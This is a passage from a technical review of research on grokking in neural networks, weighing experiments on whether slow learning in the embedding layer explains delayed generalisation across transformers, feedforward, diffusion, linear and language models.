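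In their experiment, D was 80,000, ε was 0.05, and there were 400 training examples. The two useful entries contribute 2 to an example's squared length, while the noise contributes 200. A network with 2,048 hidden units used the noise to memorise the training set by the fifth epoch and began to generalise only around the 80th.

The small network had three hidden units. It cannot exceed 75% accuracy, because it needs a fourth unit to recognise all four combinations of signs. After training, it reached about 75%, and its units pointed along three of the four combinations. These three directions become the coordinates of the transferred embedding. Ignoring the noise, they give:

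| First two entries | Label | New coordinates (z₁, z₂, z₃) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, −2 |
| −1, −1 | 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | −1 | 2, −2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | −1 | −2, 2, 0 |

The small network's embedding keeps all four combinations apart, even though the network could not classify them all. A larger network can use four ReLU units to calculate |z₃| − |z₁|, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The result is 2 when the label is 1 and −2 when it is −1. An embedding from a network with only one hidden unit does not work, because it produces a single coordinate and examples of each label fall on both sides of zero.

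The theorem concerns a larger network that starts with the three-coordinate embedding. With *n* training examples, it says that one step of gradient descent is very likely to classify all of them correctly. The error on new examples is then at most

exp(−*k*(ln *n*)²)

for some positive constant *k*. The proof trains only the weights between the three coordinates and the hidden units, and keeps the embedding and the readout fixed. It also makes several assumptions:

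- The small network has learned three of the four combinations.
- The noise is small enough, with ε at most (*n*/(D ln³*n*))^(1/4). This limit is about 0.069 in the experiment.
- The transferred embedding gives little weight to the noise. The total size of those weights is at most a constant times ε√(D/*n*).
- The new weights start small, and the learning rate is roughly in proportion to their starting size.
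- The network has at least 2 ln³*n* hidden units, or 430 for 400 examples.

The result depends mostly on the assumed limit on the embedding's noise. With the experiment's values, the noise in each new coordinate is about 0.035 times a constant, compared with a signal of 2. The group based this assumption on measurements of trained small networks and did not prove it.

The theorem therefore applies only after the small network has found the useful directions. In the experiment, that network's accuracy jumped at around epoch 100, slightly after the large network began to generalise on its own. A good embedding makes the remaining problem easy, but the theorem doesn't explain why finding one takes so long.

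### Transferring each part separately

AlquBoj and colleagues noted that transferring other layers seemed to offer similar benefits in preliminary trials, but they gave no figures. There was reason to expect this, because Chou and colleagues found that a whole encoder trained on *a* + *b* could help predict *a* − *b*. Jia ran a more complete test with two one-layer transformers. The donor network had already learned *a* + *b* modulo 113, and the new network had to learn 2*a* + *b* from 20% of the pairs.

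Jia divided the donor into the embedding, the internal block (the attention and feedforward layers) and the readout, and tested all eight combinations with 12 random seeds each. Before training, Jia rescaled every transferred matrix to match the scale of the random one it replaced, so that the networks would differ in the pattern of their weights but not in their scale.

A run counted as successful once validation accuracy had been at least 90% at 21 consecutive checks, made 50 steps apart. These checks span 1,000 steps, so the high accuracy began about 1,000 steps before the recorded time. Jia stopped timing at 30,000 steps and counted every unsuccessful run as 30,000, so the average is a capped mean, which understates the true time whenever some runs fail.

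| Parts transferred | Successful runs | Capped mean (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 12 | 27,950 |
| Block | 0 of 12 | 30,000 |
| Embedding | 12 of 12 | 4,221 |
| Readout | 12 of 12 | 2,596 |
| Embedding and readout | 12 of 12 | 1,675 |
| Embedding and block | 12 of 12 | 1,354 |
| Readout and block | 12 of 12 | 1,158 |
| All three | 12 of 12 | 1,058 |

A trained embedding greatly reduced the time to generalise, but a trained readout reduced it further. Excluding the 1,000 steps of checking, the network needed about 1,600 steps with the trained readout and about 3,200 with the trained embedding. Adding the trained embedding to a network that already had the trained readout and block saved only 100 steps. The trained block didn't help by itself, but it helped a lot with either of the other parts, probably because it needs vectors arranged the way it learned to use.

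The result also shows why transfer cannot identify the cause of the delay. If a transferred embedding helps, it must contain useful structure, but this does not show that the original network generalised late because its embedding learned slowly. That inference would make the readout an even more important cause. A trained part can help by guiding the parts that are still random. For example, a trained readout already has the answers arranged on circles, and it could shape the embedding in the way Tan and colleagues proposed. Unlike a separate learning rate, transfer changes what a layer contains at the start of training rather than how fast it learns.

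The choice of tasks may also have favoured the readout. The answers are the same 113 numbers in both tasks, so the donor's circles for the answers still fit. The inputs fit less well, because scoring the answer *c* with cos(*w*(2*a* + *b* − *c*)) requires *a* at twice the frequency of *b*, and the donor had learned to use both at the same frequency. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same task for both networks, but they did not transfer the readout separately.

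The scale of the embedding had a large effect. When Jia transferred the embedding alone and kept its trained scale, the capped mean rose from 4,221 steps to 18,033, which removed more than half of the benefit of a good arrangement. This fits the earlier point about relative step sizes under Adam.

However, the embedding's initial scale does not explain why the networks without transfer took so long. PyTorch's defaults start the embedding much larger than the other layers, but Jia's matrices all started with entries of about 0.02, so an Adam step of 0.001 was about 5% of a typical entry in every layer. Even so, only two of the 12 networks generalised in time.

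Training the donor took 5,738 steps on average. Including those steps, training with all three parts transferred took 6,796 steps, about a quarter of the capped mean without transfer. Part of the saving comes from the donor's easier task, since the same kind of network learned *a* + *b* much sooner than 2*a* + *b*.

### Two-layer transformers

The embedding mattered much more in a two-layer transformer. Jia again transferred parts from *a* + *b* to 2*a* + *b*, this time training for 10,000 steps and recording when validation accuracy was at least 95% at two consecutive checks.

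| Parts transferred | Runs that reached 95% | Capped mean (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 12 | 10,000 |
| Readout and blocks | 2 of 12 | 9,525 |
| Embedding and readout | 12 of 12 | 1,283 |
| All | 12 of 12 | 158 |

Leaving out the embedding delayed generalisation by only 100 steps in the one-layer network. Here, with two trained blocks, leaving it out lowered average test accuracy over the first 5,000 steps from 92% to 2.5%. Jia concluded that the two blocks depend on embeddings arranged as they were in the donor. The first block's output feeds the second, so an unfamiliar embedding could disrupt both, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

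Jia did not transfer either the embedding or the readout on its own in this network, so it is unclear which would have helped more. The result shows that a trained embedding matters when the other parts are already trained. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which the blocks start with random weights and can adapt to whatever embedding they receive.

High accuracy was also harder to keep than to reach. When Jia required 90% accuracy at 21 checks in a row, the capped mean with all parts transferred was 7,896 steps. In a related two-layer experiment, average test accuracy fell from 98% to 19% after the network had generalised. Restoring the earlier blocks raised it to 66%, while restoring the earlier embedding and readout gave 12%. The damage was therefore mainly in the blocks, whereas in the Muon-trained networks of Janati and colleagues, updates to the readout were usually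 the immediate cause.

### When transferred layers get in the way

Transfer can also make a network do worse. Jia trained donors to combine two permutations of five objects, *a* and *b*. The new task was to find *aba*⁻¹, which means undoing *a*, applying *b* and then applying *a* again. The table gives test accuracy at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in 30,000 steps, averaged over 12 seeds. All four networks are two-layer transformers.

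| Attention heads | Feedforward units | No transfer | Embedding and readout | All parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of size 64 | 512 | 98.5% | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| 2 of size 64 | 1,536 | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 4 of size 32 | 512 | 43.3% | – | 80.0% |
| 8 of size 32 | 1,024 | 92.7% | 78.1% | 97.9% |

In the first network, every combination of trained parts that Jia tested gave lower accuracy than starting from scratch. Transferring the readout and blocks without the embedding was worst, at 25.0%. Jia suggests that a network needs a wider feedforward layer to adapt the donor's arrangement to the new task, which fits the improvement in the second row. A trained part can save time if its structure suits the task, but otherwise the network may have to undo what the donor learned.

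Jia's last task used pairs of MNIST digits. The donor had learned to add the two digits modulo 10, and the new network had to double the first digit before adding. Convolutional layers, which turn each image into a vector, replaced the embedding table.

| Parts transferred | Mean steps to 82% validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 575 |
| Readout and blocks | 1,013 |
| Image layers | 238 |
| Image layers and readout | 217 |
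| All | 158 |

The image layers accounted for about four fifths of the time saved. Without them, transferring the other trained parts made the network slower than no transfer. The blocks mattered more when the new task was to subtract the digits. The mean was then 1,421 steps with no transfer, 400 with the image layers and readout, and 158 with everything transferred. These networks learned within about 1,500 steps even from scratch, so the experiment is better evidence about recognising digits than about a long generalisation delay.

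### Adding structure during training

Transfer gives one network the structure that another has learned. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, instead added a second loss that trained a one-layer transformer to organise its internal vectors. The transformer learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the pairs, with full-batch training. The added loss acted on the vector that enters the readout, so it could affect both the embedding and the middle layers.

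Howe sorted the training examples into groups. A linear layer turned each example's internal vector into a shorter one, rescaled to length 1, which we can call *z*. For two examples *i* and *j* in the same group, the added loss was

−ln[exp(*zᵢ* · *zⱼ*/0.1) / Σₖ exp(*zᵢ* · *zₖ*/0.1)]

where the sum covers every training example except *i*. The loss is low when an example is close to the others in its group and far from the rest. Howe multiplied it by 0.1, 0.3 or 1 and added it to the usual loss.

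The choice of groups determined what structure the loss encouraged. In a companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), Howe tested two more groupings. The table combines the results for all the strengths, from runs limited to 50,000 epochs. A network counted as generalised when its validation accuracy stayed at 95% or more for three checks.

| Examples grouped by | Runs that generalised | Median time relative to ordinary training |
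|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same *a* + *b* | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on strength |
| Same *a* − *b* | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Same numbers in the opposite order | 15 of 15 | 0.37 |
| Similar sizes of *a* and *b* | 1 of 15 | – |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | – |

The choice of groups clearly mattered, because no network trained with random groups generalised, even though these groups had the same sizes as the *a* + *b* groups and the loss had the same form. Howe concluded that the delay is the time a network needs to form the right internal structure. The random groups support this only indirectly, because the network has to memorise an unrelated pattern in the same vector that it needs for addition. At the highest strength, networks with random groups took about 10,000 to 15,000 epochs just to fit the training data.

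The correct grouping did not reliably speed up generalisation. It reduced the median time only at the highest strength, and eight of the 30 runs failed, although every ordinary run succeeded. The fastest network took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training from the same starting weights.

The added loss also increased the overall size of the weights from about 50 to between 105 and 150. To separate this effect from the grouping, Howe trained 15 networks with the ordinary loss alone but rescaled their weights to follow the same sizes. None of them generalised, so the larger weights cannot explain the successes with the *a* + *b* grouping, though they probably explain why some runs failed.

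When Howe held the overall weight size at 45, all ten networks with the *a* + *b* grouping generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. But in the companion paper, ordinary training was just as fast at about that size. The speed-up therefore came from controlling the weight size and not from the grouping. The grouping did make training less sensitive to the choice of size. Increasing the size by 10 slowed ordinary training by a factor of at least 31, compared with 1.22 with the grouping.

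The timing of the extra loss also mattered. When Howe applied the *a* + *b* grouping for only the first 2,000 epochs, all ten networks generalised, with a median speed-up of 2.7 times. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speed-up of 2.1 times. Applying it throughout gave 1.25 times, and two networks failed to generalise. Early structure seems to help the rest of training, but applying the extra loss for longer also keeps the weights large for longer.

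Grouping by *a* − *b* increased the median time to generalisation by 25%, even though it encourages the same circles of numbers as addition does and differs only in how the network combines them. This suggests that forming the circles is not the main obstacle. However, this grouping also enlarged the weights about as much as the correct one did, which could have hidden a benefit. Repeating the test with the weights held at a fixed size would show whether it did.

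The fastest grouping paired only examples such as 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and 31% of the training examples had such a partner. A network can give both orders the same internal vector by treating its two input positions alike, without arranging the numbers on a circle. Howe suggests that this grouping worked well because it put gentler pressure on the network, and the network's weights did grow less than with the *a* + *b* grouping. The 2.7-fold speed-up is therefore hard to attribute to faster learning in the embedding.

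## Do the findings hold for other tasks and architectures?

Grokking occurs in many kinds of model, including transformers, image generators and models with a single layer of weights, but the evidence about embeddings is much narrower. Several groups have found that how the inputs are encoded matters, or that a trained embedding can shorten the delay. But no other group appears to have repeated AlquBoj and colleagues' comparison of networks with and without an embedding, or their test of an embedding that learns ten times as fast as the other weights.

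### Repeats, related results and citations

No other group seems to have repeated their experiments with uneven training splits either, although a study of another question could include a repeat. The transfer finding has the best support from separate groups. Jia extended the finding of Xu and colleagues to other networks and a new task, but did not check their original figures.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the work of AlquBoj's group among explanations of grokking, but its experiments do not isolate the embedding, so the citation adds no evidence for the group's findings.

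Exact repeats matter because a small change can alter the outcome of a single run. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) reports that a change in floating-point arithmetic, the way a computer rounds decimals, reversed the outcome for 16% to 19% of random seeds. Some networks that had grokked no longer did, and others grokked that had not before. The overall share that grokked stayed about the same, so a comparison of many runs would have given a similar result, but a comparison of two runs might not have.

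The table shows where researchers have looked for each effect. It includes *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), which measures how long an embedding keeps changing after a network generalises, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), which reports on an image generator trained to add. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies in the table tested.

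| Proposed effect | Feedforward networks (multilayer perceptrons) | Transformers | Other algebraic tasks | Images | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input encoding changes the delay | Xu and colleagues: large effect | Hampton and colleagues: smaller effect | Xu and colleagues: binary codes did not prevent a late jump on multiplication | Kim and colleagues: varied images needed an extra layer | – |
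| Rarely updated tokens lengthen the delay | AlquBoj and colleagues: some support with small batches | Manir and Rupa: grokking with no token ever absent | AlquBoj and colleagues: skewed splits also hurt multiplication | – | *TIDE*: rare tokens get much weaker gradients |
| A faster embedding shortens the delay | AlquBoj and colleagues: yes, at ten times the rate | – | AlquBoj and colleagues: yes, on all four tasks | – | Kalra and Barkeshli: better loss and stability |
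| Later weights settle before the embedding | Truong: embedding keeps simplifying after generalisation | Truong: same, but a smaller change | Truong: same on multiplication and parity | Chou and colleagues: encoder first got worse on MNIST | – |
| A trained embedding shortens the delay | Xu and colleagues: yes | Jia: yes, but a trained readout helped more in one layer | Jia: mixed results on permutations | Jia: yes, with trained image layers | – |

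### Feedforward networks and transformers

On addition modulo 97, Manir and Rupa measured similar mean delays in a four-layer feedforward network (45,600 steps) and a one-layer transformer (50,800 steps). Both had learned embeddings, but their optimisers and weight decay differed, so the similarity does not show that the embedding caused the delay in both.

A change to the later layers had a much larger effect. The feedforward network used GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. When Manir and Rupa replaced GELU with ReLU, without changing the embedding or its learning rate, the mean delay rose to 196,800 steps. All five runs with each function grokked. The embedding may still have learned more slowly with ReLU, because its gradient passes through the later layers.

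Salah and Yevick placed a ReLU directly after the embedding, and grokking came significantly later. The ReLU separates E from W, so the network no longer depends only on their product. If this bilinear coupling were the main cause of the delay, removing it should have shortened the delay. However, a ReLU also blocks the gradient wherever an embedding entry is negative, which is about half of the entries at the start, so the embedding may have learned more slowly. The result therefore counts against the coupling explanation more than against the slow-embedding explanation.

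Speeding up the embedding's learning has been tested less in transformers that grok. The closest evidence comes from raising the learning rate of every weight at once. That speeds up generalisation, but in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* it did not change which arithmetic operations the networks could generalise on.

Truong's measurements complicate the idea that generalisation waits for the embedding to settle. They use effective rank, which gives weak directions less weight than strong ones. One common version is

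effective rank = exp(−Σ *qᵢ* ln *qᵢ*)

where *qᵢ* is a singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. The earlier example, a matrix with ten singular values of 1 and 87 of 0.01, has an effective rank of only about 16.

In one feedforward setting, the embedding's effective rank was about 48 when the network generalised and about 12 after much longer training. It kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. In transformers, the effective rank at generalisation was typically 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. The embedding was still changing when these networks generalised, so they did not need its final form to do so.

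The size of this lag depended on layer normalisation. A transformer without it had completed 87% of the fall in effective rank by the time it generalised. Adding normalisation alone reduced this to 25%. The feedforward network had completed 66%.

AlquBoj and colleagues, by contrast, found that the embedding's rank stayed almost constant. Truong treats the disagreement as unresolved, because the two studies used different networks and weight decay. They may also have measured rank differently.

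Other measures give a different order again. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure reached its final level an average of about 1,700 steps before generalisation. Truong also notes that the loops studied by Tang and colleagues strengthened about 1,000 steps after accuracy rose. Anyone claiming that a particular layer settles first therefore has to specify the measure.

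### When one token has two meanings

In Ootani's test, transformers learned modular arithmetic with ten digits, some of which stood for different numbers in the first and second positions. A shared embedding therefore had to serve both meanings of those digits. The "role-conflict distance" is the smallest number of swaps that would make the two sets of meanings agree. At a distance of 4, five of the ten digits had two meanings, and at a distance of 8, nine did.

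Networks grokked later as the distance grew. The rank correlation between distance and the time to generalise was 0.75 for networks with 12,000 parameters, 0.85 for those with one million and 0.84 for those with 50 million. Without any conflict, the smallest networks took a median of 700 epochs to reach 70% validation accuracy, and the largest took 2,300. At a distance of 4, seven of the 12 smallest networks reached 70% within 15,000 epochs, but none of the largest did. In each test of lower learning rates and a longer budget, at most one of the 12 large networks reached it.

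Token frequency cannot explain these differences, because the task kept every digit equally common in each position. More likely, one row of the embedding had to serve two purposes, and the later layers had to use the digit's position to distinguish them.

Ootani did not change the embedding, so the results do not show which layer was responsible. Giving each position its own embedding table would be a good test. The digits in one position could then be renamed without changing the problem, so the conflict should no longer matter. If the delay remained, something else would have to be causing it.

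### Freezing layers during training

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) froze layers early in training to find out which ones hold back learning. The transformers learned eight tasks at once. In a two-layer network with 405,000 parameters, Billa froze one layer for the first 1,000 steps and then trained the whole network as usual. The table gives the first step at which accuracy on the hardest version of each task reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints.

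| Task | Nothing frozen | First layer frozen | Second layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 800 | 1,200 | 1,300 |
| Reversing | 700 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| Comparing numbers | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Parity | 1,000 | 300 | 2,500 |
| Sorting | 1,800 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Addition | 19,500 | 11,500 | 33,500 |
| Remainders | 16,000 | 18,500 | 16,500 |
| Multiplication | Not reached | Not reached | 84,000 |

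Freezing the second layer delayed learning on all seven tasks that the ordinary network learned, but the network learned multiplication only in this condition. With the first layer frozen, the network learned four tasks later and three earlier, including addition, which it learned 8,000 steps earlier. With a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning on addition. A six-layer network showed no consistent pattern either, and Billa concluded that the experiment was not reliable causal evidence.

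The results for ordinary training support that caution. In Billa's main experiments, a network of the same size learned the hardest addition task in 7,500 steps, compared with 19,500 here. Nothing was frozen in either case, but the difference of 12,000 steps is about as large as the biggest effects of freezing. Most of the smaller delays are also shorter than the 1,000 steps of training that the frozen layer missed.

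The experiment provides little evidence about embeddings, because Billa never froze the embedding. The embedding kept training while one of the later layers was frozen, which let it learn ahead of that layer. If later layers usually learn too fast for the embedding, this should have helped, but it did not do so consistently.

But the head start was small, because the learning rate was still rising from near zero during those 1,000 steps and the embedding could not move far. The embedding weights also served as the readout, so both ends of the network got the head start. The network trained on newly generated examples at every step, not on a fixed set that it could memorise, so the times in the table are times to learn a task, not delays between fitting and generalising.

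Billa also measured the effective rank of each layer's outputs. It fell sharply in the first 1,000 steps, and it fell most in the layers nearest the output in all 32 combinations of task and network size Billa checked. On the remainder task, a four-layer network's effective rank dropped to 1.7 in the last layer but only to 8.2 in the first. Billa suggests that the layers nearest the output change first because they receive the strongest gradients. The pattern fits the idea that later layers move before the embedding, but Billa measured the outputs of the layers above the embedding, not the embedding table itself.

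Freezing layers after generalisation has given clearer results. Janati and colleagues prevented later losses of accuracy by freezing the embedding and the readout. Jia found that how well this works depends on how many layers a transformer has. Jia's networks had been given parts trained on another task and had already reached 95% validation accuracy. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy over the next 1,500 steps, averaged over 12 seeds.

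| Layers | Nothing frozen | Embedding and readout frozen | First layer frozen as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 points | 0.6 points | – |
| 2 | 80.6 points | 65.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 3 | 76.0 points | 31.3 points | 0.3 points |

Freezing the embedding and readout removed almost all of the instability in a one-layer network. In a two-layer network, most of it remained until Jia also froze the first layer. Continued updates to the embedding and readout can therefore account for the instability in a shallow network but not in a deeper one.

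### Diffusion models

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Kim and colleagues trained one to add modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for the numbers. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. The group trained it on 90% of the pairs and kept both orders of each pair on the same side of the split, so the model could not answer a held-out pair by memorising the reverse order.

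The model grokked when each letter had one fixed picture. It had no embedding table, but its first layer was a matrix that turned each picture's 1,024 pixels into a vector of 512 numbers. The 23 pictures are almost certainly linearly independent, so this matrix could give each letter any vector, just as an embedding table can.

Even so, the vectors were not concentrated on the four frequencies that the model used for addition. Those frequencies became prominent in the attention layer, and the input to the next layer contained the products needed to add angles. The model therefore generalised without a clearly organised input layer, much as Furuta and colleagues' transformer did with a frozen random embedding. The input layer may still have contained a faint version of the pattern, which the attention layer then extracted.

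The form of the pictures affected the delay. With four pictures per letter, validation accuracy rose before the model had finished fitting its training data. Cutting each picture into four pieces and giving them to the model as separate inputs lengthened the delay. The first layer then never received a whole letter, so the model had to combine information from several pieces to identify the number.

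With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the original one-layer model did not grok, even when Kim and colleagues made it wider. It grokked after they added a nonlinear layer before attention, reaching 94% validation accuracy. The added layer brought different drawings of the same letter closer together. A standard two-layer model also grokked, probably because its first layer could do the same.

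Input representation therefore determined both whether and when this model generalised. This extends the findings on encoding to images. But Kim and colleagues did not freeze the first layer or change its learning rate, so their results do not show that slow learning in that layer caused the delay.

### Delay without a token table

Some models generalise late even though they have no embedding and no hidden layers. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, studied a classifier that gives each example *x* the score *w* · *x* + *b* and uses the sign of the score to choose between two classes. They trained it by gradient descent, without weight decay, on the loss

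L = Σ exp(−*yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *b*))

where *yᵢ* is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. They assumed that a flat boundary can separate the classes and that the best one passes through the origin, so the ideal value of *b* is zero.

At first, all the training examples influence *b*. As the weights grow, the loss depends almost entirely on the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. If one class has more of these, they can push *b* away from zero. This moves the boundary away from its best position, which can lower accuracy on new examples even though every training example stays on the correct side.

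The model recovers because *w* continues to grow while *b* approaches a fixed value. The boundary's distance from the origin is |*b*|/‖*w*‖, and ‖*w*‖ grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps *t*. The error in the boundary's position therefore shrinks like

1/ln *t*

Halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to 1,000,000. This can produce a very long delay even without a slow embedding or competition between layers. Vedantam and colleagues also report that *b* behaves as predicted in a deep network trained on MNIST.

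The late rise in accuracy occurs because the boundary itself is in the wrong place for a long time, not because of a cut-off, as in Levi and colleagues' linear models. Neither model represents modular arithmetic, so they cannot show what causes the delay there, but they rule out a token embedding as a general cause of late generalisation.

In deeper networks without tokens, the first weight matrix may still act as an embedding. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) tests ways to accelerate grokking in fully connected networks on XOR, MNIST, modular addition and sparse parity. The largest speed-up came from GrokAlign, a method that should, according to the paper, make feature learning happen earlier. On sparse parity, the first matrix has to pick out the few inputs that matter, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that it can be transferred successfully. Slow learning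 of useful features could therefore be a common cause of delayed generalisation, even without tokens.

The same may be true outside neural networks. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) cites a paper called *Emergence in non-neural models*, which concerns grokking on modular arithmetic through the average gradient outer product. For a model *f* with one output and *n* training examples, this is the matrix

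M = (1/*n*) Σ ∇f(*xᵢ*)∇f(*xᵢ*)ᵀ

The gradient is with respect to the input, not the weights, so M records which combinations of inputs affect the answer. A method can learn features by using M to measure how similar two inputs are, fitting a new model with that measure, and recalculating M.

With one-hot inputs, M has a row and a column for each token in each position. Its square root assigns a vector to each token in each position, so it can act as an embedding. But updating a row doesn't depend on its token appearing in a batch, and M's updates aren't coupled to the gradient of a second weight matrix. If such a method generalises late, sparse updates and bilinear coupling can't be the reason, but slow formation of M could be.

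### Language models

He, Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer on made-up facts that it had to combine. For example, a model given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to work out when Barack's wife was born. Their dataset had 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. The model trained on every fact separately, but its two-step training questions used only 95% of them. The test questions required the other 5%.

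The model fit its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000, it began to identify the intermediate entity, such as Michelle, in its middle layers. Its answers to the test questions stabilised only after a million steps. When the group added two-step training questions that used the remaining facts, the model learned to answer new combinations within 300,000 steps.

Rare tokens probably don't explain this delay. Each entity had 20 facts, and on average only one was missing from the two-step training questions, so the entity's embedding could still be updated through the other 19. The delay seems to come from a lack of training on using particular facts. However, the group did not freeze the embedding or change its learning rate. They also used a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, so the result may not extend to ordinary language models.

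Evidence from real pretraining is less direct. Billa examined Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 0% on a logical deduction test until step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. The effective rank of the final layer's outputs on that test was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa treats this as an early sign of the later ability, but a change so early in training precedes almost everything a model learns.

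Billa does not show that the model had already fit similar examples in its training data, so the late rise in ability may not be the delayed generalisation seen in grokking. The measurements also concern the final layer, so they do not show how quickly the embedding learned.

Sparse updates should matter most for rare words. By the earlier estimate for Adam, a token that appears in one batch out of 10,000 moves at about 1% of full speed, because the square root of 0.0001 is 0.01. *TIDE* supports this, reporting very weak gradients for rare tokens. But a model also has fewer examples from which to learn a rare word's meaning, and more movement per update cannot supply the missing information. Kar's errors on rare tokens arose in a model with no input, so an embedding could not have caused them.

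To isolate the embedding, an experiment would have to raise the learning rate of the embedding rows for rare words, keep the training text the same, and then test those words in new contexts. Kalra and Barkeshli isolated the embedding's learning rate in language models, but they applied one rate to the whole embedding table and measured loss and stability, not the delay between fitting and generalising.
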